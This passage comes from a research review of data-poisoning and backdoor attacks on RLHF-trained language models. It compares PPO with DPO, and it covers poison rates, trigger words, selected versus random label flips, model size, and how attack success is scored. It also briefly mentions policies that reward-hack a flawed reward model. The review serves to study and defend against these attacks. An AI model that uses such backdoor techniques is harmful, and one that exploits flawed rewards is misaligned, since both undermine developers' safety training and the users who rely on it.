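A short run doesn't easily explain some of Sanderson and colleagues' results. Qwen3 1.7B started PPO with the SFT backdoor, yet its triggered and untriggered answers were almost indistinguishable afterward, even with 10% of the reward model's pairs poisoned. So PPO ran long enough to change behavior on triggered prompts, but the change was toward refusal. More training might eventually reverse this, once refusals on clean prompts stopped spreading to triggered ones, but there was no sign of this in the experiment. In the larger models, when clean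 DPO had suppressed the SFT backdoor, a poisoned reward model still hadn't restored it by step 7,500.

Reward-model poison without SFT poison also had almost no effect by the end of PPO. For that condition, the paper reports results only from after training. A test of 250 requests could miss a small rise in compliance, and the strong KL penalty could keep compliance near zero however long training ran. The result therefore leaves open whether ten epochs would be enough when one was not.

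A policy may stop changing before it reaches the endpoint predicted by the KL formula. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind *RLHFPoison*) edited reward models to raise or lower the reward for features such as headers and lists, then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps. When they varied β, the policy's response leveled off at about half of what the formula implied, as if β had been roughly 0.003 to 0.007 higher than its set value.

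An addition of that size wouldn't explain weak transfer. It would be negligible next to the β of 0.3 that Sanderson and colleagues used. It would matter much more at Bai and colleagues' 0.001, but a margin of 0.1 would still multiply the odds of compliance by more than 250,000. The extra resistance could be larger for a backdoor, because Wang and colleagues studied common formatting habits that the reward model valued on every prompt.

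Their results also give a reason to distrust comparisons made at a single stopping point. They ranked their edited reward models by how much each one widened the gap between the policy's training reward and the scores from stronger reward models. A forecast made before training closely matched the ranking over the first 30 steps, or about 15,000 rollouts. By step 200, after about 102,000 rollouts, the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed. The direction of change in individual features was much more stable. Someone evaluating an early checkpoint might therefore be right that a trigger raises compliance but wrong about which attack will do the most damage after more training.

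### Recent training budgets

Poisoning experiments use far fewer rollouts than some recent RLHF runs. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained a 106-billion-parameter model, ending with RLHF. Each RLHF iteration used 768 prompts with five responses each, and the team released the model from iteration 29. Those 29 iterations covered less than a third of one pass through the team's 75,815 prompts, which came from the larger Anthropic dataset that includes harmless-base. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a longer RLHF stage for NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It ran for about 800 steps, each using 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt.

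The table applies a 5% trigger frequency to each budget. The last column gives the expected number of compliant responses if the policy's base rate stays at 0.01%.

| Run | Total rollouts | Triggered rollouts | Compliant triggered rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch on harmless-base, one response per prompt | 42,537 | 2,127 | 0.2 |
| Chang and colleagues | 111,360 | 5,568 | 0.6 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | about 819,000 | about 41,000 | 4.1 |

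With the *Nemotron-Cascade* budget, the chance that the policy never produces a response that the poison rewards falls from 81% to about 2%. Small models can also have large budgets. Hugging Face's example run for a 1-billion-parameter summarization model uses a million rollouts.

The comparison reverses if we count updates instead of rollouts. Chang and colleagues made two updates per iteration, or 58 in all, and the NVIDIA team made about 800, while an epoch on harmless-base with batches of 16 takes at least 2,660. But if 5% of prompts are triggered, 44% of batches of 16 contain no triggered prompts, which almost never happens with batches of 128. So the number of rollouts or updates alone isn't enough to tell whether one run trained the backdoor more than another.

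The NVIDIA recipe has other features that would help an attacker. It has no KL penalty, and it uses GRPO, whose normalization lets a small poisoned margin affect the update as much as a large one. The team also took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. That supports Rando and Tramèr's assumption that a developer would reuse the poisoned prompts. Chang and colleagues used a ready-made reward model and only the prompts from the Anthropic data, so an attacker who flipped labels in that data would not have affected the rewards.

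Neither team tested a poisoned reward model, and their starting models may refuse triggered requests more consistently than LLaMA-2 did after SFT. But their budgets show that one epoch on harmless-base is a poor guide to how much exploration a modern run allows.

### A stronger backdoor or visible damage

Longer training also gives the policy more time for reward over-optimization, which means exploiting ordinary errors in the reward model. Rando and Tramèr saw signs of it even in their one-epoch runs. Policies trained with 10% poison answered some harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis, and a policy trained with 5% poison answered one request that contained the trigger by repeating a single word until it was cut off. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two of the eight edited reward models made the policy's answers grow so long that 48% reached the length limit with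 one model and 30% with the other.

Developers know about this risk. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training against a helpfulness reward model led to reward hacking and worse performance on complex reasoning. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last in their recipe partly to give the policy less time to exploit the reward.

A developer would see this kind of damage in answers to ordinary prompts, so it would not reveal the backdoor. It could still limit the backdoor if it led the developer to stop training early or choose an earlier checkpoint, but that protection is unreliable. Chang and colleagues' model produced over 111,000 rollouts, and its scores on the benchmarks they monitored during RLHF changed by no more than 1.3 points. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 20.8 points on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, and the team continued to a later stage that trained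 that skill.

More training would therefore probably strengthen the backdoor first, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's two-epoch run, and the developer might see no warning in time. Much longer training could lead to over-optimization that turns harmful answers to triggered prompts into nonsense, which Sanderson and colleagues would count as a failed attack. The attack success rate could thus rise and then fall, so a low rate at the end of a very long run wouldn't prove that the policy had resisted the poison throughout.

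## Reward model size and policy size

The reward models that Rando and Tramèr used for PPO had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A small reward model could weaken transfer. It might learn the trigger crudely, for example by rewarding phrases common in the dataset's harmful replies instead of harmfulness itself. It might also reverse its rankings by only a small margin, or reverse them on pairs from the dataset but not on the text the policy generates.

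Accuracy on held-out pairs can fail to reveal any of these problems. In the two-outcome calculation, with a β of 0.3 and a base rate of 1%, halving the margin from 2 to 1 lowers the converged policy's compliance from 89% to 22% but leaves accuracy unchanged. If the reward model's size matters, training a larger one on the same poisoned data should produce a stronger backdoor in the same policy.

Policy size could matter for other reasons. A larger policy may be better at responding differently to triggered and ordinary prompts, and it may start from a different base rate. Some experiments on "model size" vary only the policy, and others may vary both models at once, so neither kind can isolate the effect of the reward model's size.

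### Larger and smaller reward models

Rando and Tramèr poisoned reward models of two sizes. The table shows each model's accuracy on triggered pairs and its progress toward full reversal, calculated as before.

| Poison rate (share of harmless-base training pairs) | 7B accuracy with trigger | 13B accuracy with trigger | 7B progress toward full reversal | 13B progress toward full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
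| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 65% | 60% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 66% | 66% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 74% | 89% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 91% | 86% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 97% | 93% |

The 7B reward models learned the trigger about as well as the 13B ones. The 13B model was clearly more poisoned only at the 3% poisoning rate, and with one training run per rate, that could be luck. Even if the difference is real, the 13B model at 3% only matched the 7B model at 4%, where the policy still refused. Using a 13B reward model might therefore not have lowered the poisoning rate needed for transfer to the policy.

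Rando and Tramèr never used the 13B reward models for PPO, and their plots are normalized, so raw margins can't be compared between sizes. The larger model is also less than twice the size of the smaller one, and they note that the question needs experiments with larger models.

Baumgärtner and colleagues thought a smaller reward model might not pick up a pattern found in only a few examples. To test this in their attack on Best-of-N training, they replaced their 3-billion-parameter reward model with FLAN-T5 Large, which has about 770 million parameters (their appendix gives 330 million, probably by mistake). The table shows how often each reward model preferred a reply containing the attacker's target to the original preferred reply, averaged over six targets.

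| Dataset | Attacker's aim | Clean 3B | Poisoned 3B | Poisoned 770M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful-base | Praise | 30.5% | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| helpful-base | Criticism | 13.9% | 80.4% | 53.8% |
| SHP | Praise | 62.1% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| SHP | Criticism | 67.4% | 88.5% | 87.8% |

Size made almost no difference except for criticism on helpful-base, where the small model fell 27 points behind. A clean reward model also rated the target replies least favorably in this case. A small model may be harder to poison when the attack has to overturn a strong ordinary preference, as a "SUDO" attack does. The small model's average of 53.8% is well below the 82.8% that nearly all successful attacks reached, so some criticism attacks that worked with the larger reward model might have failed with the small one.

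The small reward model also seems to have learned more crudely, favoring the target's name but distinguishing praise from criticism less well. In the praise attacks on SHP, the 3B model preferred the original reply over one criticizing the target in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for the small model. Results varied widely between targets, though, and the researchers didn't train a policy with the small reward model. Their attack had no trigger, so neither model had to learn a preference that depends on a word in the prompt.

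*Nemotron-Cascade* has the most useful design for this question, although it did not test poisoning. It trained one 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With the 72B model, answer lengths were much more stable. This suggests another way a small reward model could hinder a backdoor. If it gives long refusals high scores, PPO can increase the reward on triggered prompts without producing harmful answers.

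A reward model's starting model can matter as well as its size. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO worked much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored highly on the benchmark. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the 13B policies learned from reward models built on the 7B model. This mismatch didn't noticeably protect them, since the threshold was the same as for the 7B policies. However, the mismatch was mild because both models belong to the LLaMA-2 family.

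### BadGPT

A reward model about a hundred times smaller than Rando and Tramèr's has passed a backdoor on to the policy almost perfectly. *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used DistilBERT, a compressed text model with about 66 million parameters, as the reward model and GPT-2, which the paper lists at 1.5 billion parameters, as the policy.

The task was to classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. The researchers poisoned 10% of the reward model's training data with the trigger "cf", then fine-tuned GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, adding the trigger to prompts to activate the backdoor. In one example, the policy labels a scathing review "negative", but switches to "positive" when "cf" appears in the question.

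| Model | Accuracy without trigger, clean training | Accuracy without trigger, poisoned training | Attack success rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (DistilBERT) | 92.72% | 92.47% | 97.23% |
| Policy (GPT-2) | 93.76% | 92.64% | 98.37% |

So a reward model can learn a trigger and pass it on to a much larger policy without having billions of parameters or sharing the policy's architecture.

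But this experiment made transfer easy in several ways. The policy chose between two one-word answers, so, unlike a model trained to refuse, it probably gave the attacker's answer fairly often before training. Because the answers were single words rather than paragraphs, the reward model also had little unfamiliar text to judge. Movie reviews are also easier to label consistently than harmful conversations. The clean reward model was right about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for Rando and Tramèr's, so its margins were probably wider.

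The attacker also had more control. Shi and colleagues assume that the victim downloads both the reward model and the reinforcement learning code from the attacker, who can make the trigger as common as necessary. Rando and Tramèr's attack also succeeded at a poison rate of 10%. Shi and colleagues report no lower rates, so their result doesn't conflict with a threshold near 5%. The result shows that small reward models don't always block transfer, but not how a small one would score long harmful answers when only 1% of its data is poisoned.

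Transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to size. In the attack on "How" questions, Wang and colleagues built every reward model and policy from the same LLaMA-7B model, yet only the carefully chosen label flips transferred well.

### Policies from 1.7 to 13 billion parameters

Rando and Tramèr used 7B reward models throughout, so the threshold that their 7B and 13B policies shared is fairly clean evidence about the effect of policy size. They conclude that robustness doesn't depend on model size, but they tested only a narrow range of sizes.

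Sanderson and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes and found a large difference. Their combined attack survived PPO in the 4B and 8B policies but not in Qwen3 1.7B, even at 10% reward-model poisoning. They call this a capacity threshold.

The larger policies may also have had larger reward models. Sanderson and colleagues say that the clean reward model used for scoring answers started from the same base model as the policy, but they don't state the size of the poisoned ones. If they built those the same way, they trained the 1.7B policy with a 1.7B reward model and the 8B policies with 8B reward models. The smallest policy might then have lost its backdoor because its reward model gave harmful answers too little extra reward. They don't report how the poisoned reward models scored triggered pairs, which would help check this.

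The 1.7B policy had already learned the backdoor during SFT, so it was large enough to represent it. But a smaller policy may more easily generalize refusals from ordinary prompts to triggered ones. This would explain the results as well as a weak reward model would.

Policies of about 2 billion parameters are not always safe. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy in *GREAT* acquired a backdoor, as did the GPT-2 policy in *BadGPT*. Before PPO, those policies probably produced the attacker's target response more often than a model trained on thousands of refusals would.

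Very small policies may appear robust because PPO teaches them almost nothing. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) studied PPO without poisoning on models with 70 to 500 million parameters. Rewards rose by more than 0.2 only when the starting model's perplexity was below about 20. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The smallest model didn't improve on any task, so a poisoned reward model would presumably have had little effect on it either. A failure to learn can't explain the Qwen3 1.7B result, because PPO did change that model's answers to triggered prompts.

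Policy size may also affect how quickly training exploits a reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed reward model that writes out a judgment instead of returning only a number. When the reward model reasoned before judging, the 8B policy's quality peaked at around step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training. The experiment doesn't establish why the larger policies peaked sooner.

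A backdoor is also a weakness in the reward model, so a larger policy might learn it in fewer steps. If so, comparing policies after the same number of steps could make the smaller one look more robust when it was only slower to learn. But a larger policy could also learn refusals sooner, making harmful answers rarer before PPO has reinforced any of them.

### Scaling results without PPO

Other kinds of poisoning often work better on larger models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models generally learned harmful behavior from poisoned fine-tuning data faster than smaller ones, though the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

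Results from poisoned preference data are less consistent still. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested 22 models, mainly with DPO. One attack poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data to make models mention a chosen name when the prompt ended with "What do you think?" For these models, the average increase in answers mentioning the name was:

| Model family | Size | Increase in triggered answers mentioning the name (percentage points) |
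|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7B | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14B | 78 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32B | 54 |
| Llama-2 | 7B | 67 |
| Llama-2 | 13B | 12 |

With DPO, the larger Llama-2 model was much less vulnerable than the smaller one, but Rando and Tramèr found the same poisoning threshold for both sizes with PPO. The DPO scaling trend may therefore not carry over to PPO.

Larger models may also retain backdoors better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain three models, so that the finished agents would run an attacker's command when a certain company name appeared in a file path. They trained every model on the same amount of text, then applied SFT, DPO and GRPO using clean data. The attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts for the 0.6B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for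 the 4B model.

This resembles the pattern in Sanderson and colleagues' results. But the clean training used by Hu and colleagues put little pressure on the agents to unlearn the command. The 4B model's success rate was 92.0% after SFT and 91.3% after DPO. PPO on harmlessness data, by contrast, directly rewards refusals that compete with the backdoor.

The amount of clean data is a separate issue from model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested pretrained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the larger models trained on proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the 13B model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

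The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

If the same were true of reward models and PPO, the 5% threshold would mislead developers with larger datasets. The 2,127 poisoned pairs at that threshold would make up only about 0.2% of a dataset of one million pairs. But the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments included neither a poisoned reward model nor PPO, and the other scaling results in this section don't test that combination either.

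Baumgärtner and colleagues' appendix allows a rough check for reward models. They added the same mix of 2,000 poisoned pairs to each of two datasets, helpful-base and SHP, which is about eight times larger. The reward model's preference for target replies rose from 22.2% to 87.8% on helpful-base, but only from 64.7% to 78.7% on SHP, although it had room to rise further. With 3,500 poisoned pairs, it reached 89.8% on SHP. The extra clean data may have diluted the poison, but the two datasets also contain very different kinds of replies.

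Dilution could matter more in PPO than in supervised training, because the policy is rewarded for refusing on the extra clean prompts, which works against the backdoor. A fixed number of poisoned pairs might therefore be enough to corrupt reward models trained on datasets of many sizes, but not to backdoor the policies trained with them.

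## Whether PPO is more robust than DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs as PPO-based RLHF and aims at the same final policy, but it needs no rollouts. If the same poison backdoors a policy trained with DPO but not one trained with PPO, the reward model or the rollouts probably stop it. Two studies have compared the methods on harmless-base. One is widely cited as showing that DPO is more vulnerable, although its closest comparison found no difference. The other found a large difference but changed several training settings along with the method.

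### How DPO learns from a poisoned pair

The ideal RLHF policy gives each response a probability proportional to its SFT probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around to work out the reward that any given policy implies. The implied margin between the chosen and rejected responses is

$$h = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

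DPO puts $h$ into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward model's margin and minimizes $-\log\sigma(h)$ by adjusting the policy directly. In a poisoned pair, $y_c$ is the harmful response, so each update on that pair makes it more likely, relative to the harmless response, when the trigger is present. The harmful text is already in the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate it during training.

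At the start of DPO training, the policy is identical to the SFT model, so $h$ is zero and the slope of the loss has size 0.5, whether the SFT model complies with 1% of triggered prompts or one in a million. Under PPO, the average push toward compliance shrinks roughly in proportion to this base rate. In the two-outcome calculation with a β of 0.1, lowering the base rate from 1% to 0.01% makes DPO take about 2.3 times as long to reach 50% compliance. The same change makes PPO without a KL penalty take 93 times as long.

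DPO is therefore a good control for the exploration problem. If a low base rate is what protects a policy under PPO, training on the same data with DPO should backdoor it. If both methods resist poisoning equally well, the cause is more likely something they share, such as noisy labels.

The effect of a flipped label is also easier to predict under DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the fact that flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by the gradient of $h$, which is constant for log-linear policies. A defender can then calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. In a neural network, the shift changes during training. Under PPO, the damage also depends on rollouts that are only generated during training.

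DPO is an imperfect control because it removes the separate reward model as well as the rollouts, so a difference between the methods could also come from a reward model that misjudges the policy's own text. DPO could also have a transfer gap of its own. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so training can lower the loss by making the harmless response less likely, without making the harmful one likely enough to appear.

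### Random and selected poison

In the best-known comparison, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to backdoor a model trained with DPO, whereas PPO requires at least 4%. But the 0.5% figure is for pairs the attacker carefully selected, while the 4% figure comes from Rando and Tramèr's experiments with randomly chosen pairs.

Pathmanathan and colleagues used harmless-base, added a trigger to the end of the poisoned prompts and flipped the labels, as in the PPO study. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with LoRA, a β of 0.1 and a batch size of 16. To choose which pairs to poison, they trained a DPO policy on clean data and calculated $h$ for every pair. They then poisoned the pairs with the highest $h$, where the clean policy most strongly favored the harmless response. Flipping such a pair creates a large error for DPO to correct.

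The researchers generated answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger and scored them with a clean reward model. The table shows how much more harmful the trigger made the answers by this measure, after two and five epochs of DPO. Higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

| Model | Poisoned pairs | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 4% poison | 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Random | −0.20 → 0.08 | −0.04 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 3.02 | 2.12 → 4.26 |
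| Llama 2 7B | Selected | 0.78 → 2.46 | 1.32 → 2.95 | 5.42 → 5.55 | 4.93 → 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Random | 0.35 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.58 | 1.63 → 3.01 | 1.57 → 3.57 |
| Mistral 7B | Selected | 0.29 → 1.62 | 3.59 → 4.57 | 5.69 → 6.22 | 6.65 → 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B | Random | 0.23 → −0.12 | −0.40 → 1.80 | 4.72 → 5.25 | 5.90 → 6.27 |
| Gemma 7B | Selected | 2.65 → 2.49 | 5.33 → 5.00 | 6.01 → 5.98 | 6.11 → 7.23 |

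None of the three models acquired a clear backdoor with 0.5% random poison, even after five epochs, but all three did with 4% or 5%. In the longer version of their paper, Pathmanathan and colleagues write that random poison took effect at around 4–5% under both DPO and PPO, and that DPO was no more vulnerable to it than PPO.

The DPO experiments included no poisoning rate between 1% and 4%, so DPO's threshold for random poison could be well below 4%. Gemma's score of 4.72 after two epochs at 4% suggests that its threshold lies between those rates. Llama 2, the model family used in the PPO study, scored only 0.41 after two epochs at 4% but 3.02 after five, so its threshold under DPO depends on how long training lasts, as it does under PPO.

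Selecting which pairs to poison clearly helped, although the 0.5% figure overstates the benefit. On Llama 2, 0.5% selected poison came close to 4% random poison after five epochs, with triggered answers averaging 3.42 and 3.43 on GPT-4's harmfulness scale of 1 to 5. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison. Selected poison at 1% roughly matched or beat 4% random poison on all three models, so the advantage of selection is closer to fourfold than eightfold.

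The team also compared DPO and PPO using 10% random poison and a β of 0.1 for both. PPO had one epoch of reward-model training and one of reinforcement learning, while DPO had two epochs because it learns the reward and the policy together. The resulting backdoors were similar. This is the fairest comparison in the study, but 10% is well above the rates at which random poison starts to work for both methods. A test at 3% would have been more useful, because two methods with thresholds of 2% and 5% could look alike at 10%.

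The conference version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), keeps the contrast between 0.5% and 4% in its abstract but leaves out the direct comparison and the statement that random poison affected both methods alike. Sanderson and colleagues later cited the work as establishing that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO.

### Would selected poison work against PPO?

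Pathmanathan and colleagues reply to the objection that they compared selected poison with random poison. They point out that Rando and Tramèr also tried selection, using an "oracle" attacker who poisons the pairs with the widest reward gap under a clean reward model, and that it didn't make the attack on PPO more efficient. They suspect that PPO's two levels of learning, first a reward model and then a policy, protect it from carefully chosen poison.

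This has a plausible mechanism. DPO trains the policy directly on the selected responses, whereas PPO uses them only to train the reward model, and the policy receives only the prompts from the selected pairs. Choosing better pairs can widen the reward model's margin, but it doesn't add triggered prompts or make the policy more likely to comply with them.

The one PPO run with oracle poison, at a 3% rate, gives this idea some support. The poison reversed the reward model's judgments about as thoroughly as 5% random poison did. But Rando and Tramèr list only longer training and a single topic as changes that allowed an attack with less than 5% poison. So the oracle poison seems to have reversed the reward model without creating a clear backdoor in the policy. They plot this run's result without giving figures, so a weak effect is possible.

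The two-level explanation doesn't work at 0.5%. Oracle selection did worse than random selection in the reward model, which trains on pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss as DPO. Oracle selection's advantage had disappeared before PPO began, so the second level of learning can't be responsible.

A more likely reason is that the two selection methods choose different pairs. The oracle uses the margin of a separate reward model, while the DPO method uses changes in the attacked model's own probabilities. Under the DPO method, Llama 2's top choices barely overlapped with Mistral's or Gemma's, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, far more than chance. All three models should have picked many of the same pairs if the method simply found those with the most obvious difference in harmfulness.

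Nobody seems to have attacked PPO with pairs chosen by the method used against DPO, so PPO might also be vulnerable when only 1% of the data is poisoned. It isn't obvious how to adapt the method, because the attacker would have to decide whether to select pairs for their effect on the reward model or on the policy.

Selection also requires the attacker to have the clean dataset, a copy of the model being trained and the freedom to choose which pairs to poison. A crowdworker who labels whatever pairs they are assigned has none of these. The random-poison results are more relevant to that kind of attacker, and they don't show that PPO is safer.

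An attacker also can't easily do without the trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels on Mistral without adding one, they had to poison 25% of the data even when they chose which examples to poison. This had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random.

### A larger difference on newer models

Sanderson and colleagues found a much clearer difference between the methods, and they chose the poisoned pairs at random for both. They used DPO to train the same kind of SFT models as in their PPO experiments, on harmless-base with the same trigger. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B. The rates are shares of different datasets, so the third column gives the number of examples.

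| SFT poison (share of refusal examples) | DPO poison (share of preference pairs) | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | up to 180 | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 851 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 448 | 100% |

Under DPO, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs was enough for the attack to succeed completely, even with clean SFT data. Under PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's training data had almost no effect on its own, and Qwen3 1.7B resisted even the combined attack.

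The test with two different triggers also suggests that PPO is more robust than DPO for Llama-3 8B. With 1% of the DPO pairs poisoned, the preference trigger lowered the average answer score from 1.14 to −5.23, although the SFT data contained only the other trigger. Under PPO, the preference trigger had almost no effect even with 3% of the data poisoned.

The exploration problem predicts these results. The SFT stage taught the models to refuse firmly, so PPO probably had few harmful answers to reward, while DPO could train on the ones in the dataset. This also fits the finding that the attack needed SFT poison to succeed under PPO, whereas under DPO SFT poison only reduced the number of poisoned examples required. With DPO, the attack worked slightly better with 448 poisoned examples across both stages than with 638 in the preference data alone.

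But the two pipelines also differed in ways that could produce a similar gap:

| Setting | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | All | LoRA adapter |
| β | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00008 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine, with warmup | Linear |

The most serious difference is β. Suppose the poisoned margin is 1 point and the base rate is 0.1%. According to the endpoint formula, a fully trained policy complies with 96% of triggered prompts when β is 0.1, but with only 2.7% when β is 0.3. The stronger penalty could therefore explain nearly the whole result without any exploration problem. A wider margin would weaken that explanation, but the paper doesn't report the margin.

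The other differences probably matter less. Sanderson and colleagues used the higher learning rate to make up for LoRA, and PPO with those settings removed an SFT backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time. Still, removing a backdoor may be easier than building one, because most of the training prompts reward refusal.

LoRA might help explain why the two studies disagree about DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter on Llama 2 for two epochs and found that 1% random poison had almost no effect. Sanderson and colleagues trained every parameter of Llama-3 8B for one epoch and found a large effect at the same rate. The models and triggers also differed, so DPO, like PPO, has no fixed threshold at which poisoning works.

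The studies suggest that PPO's advantage depends on the starting model and the penalty, β. Pathmanathan and colleagues found similar backdoors under the two methods when β was the same and the poison rate was high. Sanderson and colleagues found a large difference at lower rates, with a starting model that refused more firmly and a stronger penalty for PPO. Rerunning their PPO pipeline with a β of 0.1 would show how much of the gap is due to the penalty.

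### What theory predicts

Nika and colleagues compare the methods mathematically and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They measure resistance by how many preference pairs an attacker must add to make training converge on a chosen policy. They prove that attacking DPO takes at least a certain multiple of the pairs needed to attack RLHF, and that this multiple tends to rise the further the chosen policy is from the starting one.

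DPO did not resist better than PPO in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. The theorem might seem to predict that it would, since teaching a model that refuses everything to comply with triggered requests is a large change, but the theorem's assumptions make this less of a contradiction. The proof assumes that both methods always reach the exact optimum, so the RLHF policy never faces the exploration problem of having to discover a harmful response by sampling. It also assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features and that policies are log-linear.

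The theorem also assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who knows the full training setup and can create a pair with any desired difference between its responses. Nika and colleagues leave label flipping for future work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an attacker who can only flip labels must work with a fixed set of pairs. Both experiments on harmless-base limit the attacker in this way.

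DPO's advantage in the theorem also depends on a penalty that standard DPO doesn't have. Nika and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the policy's parameters and their starting values, with weight $\lambda$. Without this penalty, their lower bound for DPO is negative and therefore uninformative. Even with it, the bound can be negative when there is a lot of clean data, unless the target policy is far enough from the starting one.

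In the simplest case, with no clean data and the same features for rewards and policies, the formulas imply that DPO needs about $1/\beta^2$ times as many poisoned pairs as RLHF, or 100 times as many when β is 0.1. This is because both methods use the same penalty weight $\lambda$, but the reward parameters that produce a given policy are β times the size of the change in the policy's parameters. The penalty is therefore much smaller for RLHF for the same change in behavior. Rescaling the penalty would remove the difference, so we can learn little from this part of the result about DPO and PPO as developers use them.

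### Other methods that skip the rollouts

If exploration protects PPO, other methods that learn directly from a fixed dataset should also be vulnerable. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the universal backdoor attack to DPO and three other such methods, IPO, KTO and ORPO, and questioned the robustness of all four, which fits this prediction. But Baumann compared the results with earlier published ones, so differences between the setups could again affect any ranking against PPO.

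The methods may not be equally vulnerable, because they use the data differently. IPO is close to DPO, but as Fu and colleagues explain, it trains the gap between the two log-probability ratios toward a fixed target, whereas DPO always rewards a larger gap. A poisoned pair therefore stops widening the gap once it reaches the target, which might limit how strong the backdoor becomes. ORPO adds ordinary SFT on the chosen response, which should help an attacker because it raises the probability of the harmful text itself, not just its probability relative to the rejected response.

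KTO learns from individual responses marked as good or bad rather than from pairs. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used feedback from ordinary users to plant false information in a model and found similar effects with KTO and DPO. The DPO test used 2,000 preference pairs, 10% poisoned, and the planted information appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Poisoned preferences can have a fairly weak effect on what a model writes even without an exploration problem.

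## How to measure transfer and separate the explanations

How researchers score the policy's answers partly determines whether 4% poison looks safe and 5% looks dangerous. Attack success rates, average clean-reward scores and the gap between triggered and untriggered scores can lead to different conclusions about the same policy.

### One policy, several success rates

In Rando and Tramèr's printed samples, the 13B policy trained on 10% poison answered four of the eight triggered prompts with "Sure thing!" and two more with "Yes!" and "Got it!", adding nothing harmful. It answered seven of the eight untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis.

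Sanderson and colleagues would count those six affirmative replies as successful attacks, because they count any reply that agrees to a harmful request. One of their own examples of a success is "I'm here to help with that request." *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses the opposite rule, under which a reply that only promises help is a failure. A cruder method, keyword matching, counts every reply that contains no standard refusal phrase, so even an ellipsis is a success. Applied to the 13B policy's answers, the rules give:

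| Scoring rule | Successes on triggered prompts | Successes on untriggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Any agreement counts | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Only harmful content counts | at most 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Any reply without a refusal phrase counts | 8 of 8 | at least 7 of 8 |

The backdoor appears perfect under the first rule, weak under the second and almost absent under the third. The choice of rule can also change which poison rate appears to produce the stronger backdoor. The average clean-reward scores show a stronger backdoor at 10% poison than at 5%, but six of the 13B policy's eight triggered answers at 5% contained something specific, compared with at most two at 10%.

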